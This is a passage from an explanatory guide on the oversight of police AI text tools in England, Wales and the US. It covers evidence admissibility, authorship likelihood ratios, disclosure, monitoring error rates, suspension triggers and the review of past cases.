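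The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Criminal Practice Directions 2023 as amended July 24* (2024) set four conditions for expert opinion. It must be relevant, the court must need it, the witness must be competent to give it, and it must be reliable enough. Judges can consider the quality of the data, the margin of uncertainty and whether the expert had all the relevant information. They must also watch for a technique that was "not appropriate for use in the particular case". An expert would have trouble showing that a tool was appropriate for attributing threatening text messages if it had been tested only on escort advertisements from ten years earlier.

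Experts for the prosecution must declare that they have recorded, retained and revealed relevant material and compiled an index of it, which they can't do for search results that nobody saved. Since November 2025, the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Fourth Amendment to the Criminal Practice Directions 2023* (2025) has also required experts to disclose any material warning from a professional or regulatory body, and past criticism even if they have since resolved it.

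A separate statutory code sets quality standards for forensic science. Its second version, the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities statutory code of practice version 2* (2025), took effect in October 2025. The law defines forensic science widely, but the regulator decides which activities the code covers, as the CPS's *Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021 and the Forensic Science Regulator's Code* explains. Anyone relying on an authorship method outside the code would still have to satisfy the judge that it was reliable, and the judge would have no official standard to compare it with.

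American federal courts, and most state courts, use a similar approach based on the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert*. The judge considers several factors, none of which is decisive on its own: whether anyone has tested the method, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, its known or potential error rate, whether standards control its use, and whether the relevant scientific community widely accepts it.

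Saxena's linking method would do reasonably well on testing and publication, but it has no single error rate to give the judge, because the share of false links changes with the collection police search. It also has no agreed standard for setting the threshold.

These tests apply to experts, so they don't cover an ordinary witness who repeats what the software produced. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces the summary of a forthcoming article by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin. Bellin argues that no American evidence rule directly prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator. A judge might still exclude such testimony under more general rules, for instance as unfairly prejudicial.

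The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, has tried to close the gap with a new Rule 707. Under its latest draft, anyone offering AI output without an expert witness would have to show that the output meets the reliability requirements for expert testimony. They would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system produced the output, and they would have to notify the other side. Some commentators thought the rule premature, but others, including the ACLU, replied that courts already see such evidence, especially in criminal cases.

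Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee decided in May 2026 to study the draft further, and that its parent committee agreed in June. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as close to shelving the project. Bellin would use the rule against hearsay, which restricts second-hand statements. The committee doubts that this rule applies, because the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine whoever made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine software.

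### How strong is an authorship match?

An expert who testifies about authorship should say how strongly the writing supports one explanation over another. Some forensic linguists still describe this only in words, but others calculate a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of this similarity if one person wrote both texts ÷ probability of this similarity if different people did

Suppose an expert compares a threatening message with a suspect's emails. In tests on similar writing, 40% of pairs by the same author show this degree of similarity, but only 0.2% of pairs by different authors do. The likelihood ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.002, or 200. European forensic laboratories commonly use a verbal scale on which a ratio of 200 is "moderately strong" support for a single author.

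It does not mean that the suspect is 200 times more likely to have written the message than not. That depends on the other evidence:

odds after the comparison = odds before the comparison × likelihood ratio

If 5,000 people were equally likely to have written the message, the odds that the suspect wrote it are 1 to 4,999 before the comparison. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 200 gives odds of about 1 to 25, or a chance of about 4%. About ten of the other people would match the message just as well. If phone records had already narrowed the field to ten people, the same ratio would raise the suspect's chance from 10% to about 96%.

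The expert should therefore state the ratio and leave the final probability to the court, which hears the rest of the evidence. The defence should also know whether police found the suspect by searching thousands of writers for the closest match. If they did, the match is what made this person a suspect, and the prosecution needs other evidence to distinguish the suspect from other writers who also matched well.

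A likelihood ratio is only as reliable as the tests behind it. People write threats differently from work emails, so test pairs consisting only of emails could give a misleading figure for a threat. In *R v T*, a 2010 case about shoe prints, the Court of Appeal objected to an expert calculating a ratio without sufficiently reliable data on how common the shoes were. Authorship experts can face the same objection because there are few good records of how often people in a given trade or region use a particular spelling.

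### When a tool only started the inquiry

Prosecutors may never need to mention a tool that only pointed detectives towards a suspect. Suppose a search returns 115 advertisements and the defendant's comes ninth. Detectives recognise the defendant's name, investigate nobody else on the list and find payment records that prove their case. The defence might still want to know about the eight advertisements that ranked higher.

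In England and Wales, police must keep material that has some bearing on the investigation and tell the prosecutor about it. The prosecutor must then disclose anything that might reasonably undermine the prosecution case or help the defence. In some cases the search results may no longer matter once the payment records have established who paid, but a prosecutor who doesn't know about the search can't make that judgement. Police should list every use of a text tool among the unused material, including searches that found nothing.

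American prosecutors must disclose evidence that is favourable to the defence and material to guilt or punishment, under *Brady v. Maryland*. This test is narrower, so a tool's part in starting an inquiry can more easily stay hidden. Many defendants in both countries also plead guilty before they have seen everything, so police should pass the record to the prosecutor before the charging decision.

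Police may have good reason to protect a method, since traffickers who know how a tool works can avoid it. In England, they can ask a judge for permission to withhold sensitive material. They should not invent another origin for the inquiry, or retrace it by a different route and present only that route, because the court then can't ask about the tool's errors. American critics call this practice parallel construction.

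AI may soon help to decide what the defence sees as well. Police Professional's *Home Office backs AI-assisted disclosure reforms to reduce police bureaucracy* (2026) reports that in July the government accepted 35 of 45 recommendations from an independent review of disclosure, including legislation for the use of AI. The existing guidance dates from 1996, before smartphones, so the case for reform is strong. But if the same software searches a phone for evidence of guilt and then for anything that helps the defence, it could miss the same slang or sarcasm both times. Using a different method for the second search and checking a random sample of the remaining messages would protect the defence better.

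### The Civil Justice Council's proposals

Civil courts in England and Wales may soon require some witnesses to declare how they used AI. The Civil Justice Council, an advisory body, published its final report on the subject in October 2026. Its 15 recommendations do not apply to criminal courts, and they would take effect in civil courts only if the committee that writes the rules adopted them.

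Under the proposals, a witness of fact would declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the substantive content of their statement. *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (Legal Futures, 2026) reports that the council wants the evidence to be in the witness's own words. *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (Carolino, 2026) explains that the declaration would not bar any particular tool. A witness could presumably use software to transcribe what they said, but not to make it more persuasive.

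Experts could let AI influence the substance of their reports if they declared it in enough detail for the other side and the court to test the evidence. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports that a judge gave experts an instruction along these lines within days.

Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* adds that the council rejected a general duty on lawyers to declare AI use in their written arguments or name the tools they used. Lawyers already answer for the accuracy of those documents, and the other side can check a legal argument against the cases it cites, whereas nobody can check a witness's memory that way.

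In a criminal version of the witness declaration, the officer who prepared the statement should also sign a declaration and attach the prompt. In *R v Gibson* a police officer wrote the prompt, and a victim who signs a statement may not know what an officer typed. For a linking tool, the expert's declaration is the better model, because the software is meant to have an influence.

### Monitoring a tool in use

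A tool that passed its tests can get worse because the vendor changes it or because the texts it analyses change, for example when a website replaces free text with checkboxes. Running the same 100 test pairs every month will reveal changes in the software, but not in how people write. To detect changes in writing, the force also needs recent texts whose authorship or outcome it has established independently.

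The College of Policing notes in its guidance that a tool's performance may vary between tasks and locations. A force should therefore calculate error rates separately for groups such as non-native speakers, adults and children, and for each website. It should interpret the rates for small groups cautiously, because if a tool makes no errors in 20 cases involving non-native speakers, its true error rate for them could still be about 14%.

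Reviewers' decisions can give an earlier warning of problems than case outcomes. If two analysts who used to agree on most links start to disagree, the texts may have become harder to compare or the instructions may be unclear. If all reviewers suddenly start accepting every link, the reviews may have become a formality. Planting errors for reviewers to find can help confirm this.

Complaints are useful, but people who don't know a tool selected them can't complain about it, so a long period without complaints is weak evidence that the tool works. The force should also record objections from its own analysts, from defence lawyers and from groups that support sex workers or victims.

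Random checks of unflagged material are the only item on this list that directly measures what a filtering tool misses. Suppose a tool leaves 100,000 messages unflagged, and staff read 300 of them, chosen at random, without finding a true case. The largest rate of true cases reasonably consistent with that result comes from

(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05,

which gives a *p* of about 1%. If the true rate were higher, a clean sample of 300 would turn up less than 5% of the time. Statisticians often use a shortcut, dividing three by the sample size. The 100,000 unflagged messages could therefore still hide up to 1,000 true cases.

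If the tool correctly flagged 400 messages, its sensitivity could be as low as 400 in 1,400, or 29%, even though the sample contained no missed cases. To bring the upper limit down to 100 hidden cases, staff would have to read about 3,000 messages and find nothing. At two minutes each, that takes 100 hours instead of 10. A force can spread the work over ten months, as long as neither the tool nor the messages change much in that time.

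Finding one true case among the 300 would suggest about 330 in the whole collection, with an upper limit of roughly 1,600. Staff should use a random procedure to choose the sample rather than pick messages that look interesting. They can also read extra messages that scored just below the threshold, where misses are more likely, but must count these separately.

This check assumes that a reader can recognise a true case, which is often reasonable for a death threat. But a reader can't rule out trafficking from an advertisement, so the force could instead check a random sample of unflagged phone numbers against existing trafficking cases. This would find only some of the missed cases, so the force's estimate of how many it missed would be a minimum.

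### What published police audits have found

The clearest recent example of an audit changing a British police tool involves facial recognition rather than text analysis. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested software that compares photographs with those in the Police National Database. It found that, at some settings, the software wrongly returned people from some demographic groups more often than people from others. According to the Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*, the department bought a different algorithm, had it independently tested and planned an operational trial.

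The Home Office also emphasises that a trained user and an investigating officer have always had to review every possible match. That reduces the risk, but reviewers still see more false matches for some groups than for others, and they could mistakenly accept any of them. Buying a better algorithm also does not help people whom police wrongly investigated because of the old one.

Walley and Glasspoole-Bird evaluated a text tool that Hertfordshire police used to turn recorded interviews with domestic abuse victims into witness statements. Their Open University report, *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI*, says that the statements were less readable than officers' own and that the software sometimes invented details. The evaluation covered version 1. A later version may be better, but the force would have to test it to find out.

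The College of Policing's review of digital investigation tools was due to finish in April 2026, but no results appear to have been published by early December. The review probably wouldn't have produced error rates, because it was designed to compare the tools' functions, costs and introduction in a small group of forces, and to develop measures for later studies.

### Suspending a tool

A force should decide before launch what would make it stop using a tool. Once staff depend on the software and managers have defended its cost, they will always find a reason to wait for another month of data. These triggers suit a force whose linking tool judged 80 of 100 test pairs correctly in its trial, and which also uses software to draft statements and search for threats.

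| Trigger | Immediate response | Before normal use resumes |
|---|---|---|
| The linking tool gets 70 or fewer of 100 test pairs right | Stop new searches | Find the cause and pass a test on new pairs |
| An invented fact reaches a signed statement | Stop drafting with that version | Check other statements it produced |
| The vendor changes the model without notice | Restore the old version or stop | Repeat the original tests |
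| The software stops saving its logs | Stop | Restore the logs and account for the missing period |
| A random check finds a missed death threat | Act on the threat and read more unflagged messages | Lower the threshold and sample again |

If the linking tool's accuracy were still 80%, it would score 70 or below only about once in 100 tests, so the first trigger would rarely stop a sound tool. A force shouldn't wait for statistical proof after a serious individual error, such as an invented fact in a statement.

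In the last row, the tool stays on because turning it off could leave thousands of messages unread. Every suspension plan needs a substitute, such as keyword searches and extra staff, and the force should practise using it. Otherwise, when the first serious fault appears, the force will have to choose between using a faulty tool and having no tool at all.

Any analyst should be able to stop using a tool on their own case, and a duty manager should be able to suspend it across the force the same day. The person accountable for the tool may have recommended buying it, so a senior officer from outside the project should decide when to restart it. An ethics committee could advise that officer. The vendor can explain a fault but should have no part in the decision.

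### Reopening past cases

After a force suspends a tool, how much work it faces depends on what it logged. Suppose version 4.2 of a linking tool produced too many false links for three months. The force finds 600 searches in the log, from which analysts accepted 90 links. Police acted on 25 of these, and four cases ended in convictions. If the log had no version numbers, the force might have to re-examine several years of cases.

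Reviewers should start with anyone in prison or awaiting trial, then work through the other cases where police acted, and finally the remaining links. Someone who didn't work on the original case should read the source material without seeing the tool's score, and ask what evidence would remain if the link had never existed. In the Tulsa and Wichita case, the payment records would remain. Another case might depend on a phone search that police could not have justified without the link.

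If the fault had instead made the tool miss true links, the force would have to repeat the 600 searches with a working version rather than review the 90 accepted links, since the missing results may include a victim.

The force should tell prosecutors about affected cases without waiting to finish its review, so that they can inform the defence, including in cases that ended with a guilty plea. In England and Wales, a convicted person can appeal or ask the Criminal Cases Review Commission to consider sending the case back to the Court of Appeal, but can do neither effectively without knowing that the tool was faulty.

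Most people affected by a false link never go to court. The force has to correct its own network charts and ask every agency that received the link to confirm that it has done the same. If officers visited someone because of the link, the force should tell that person about the mistake, unless contacting them again could put them in danger.
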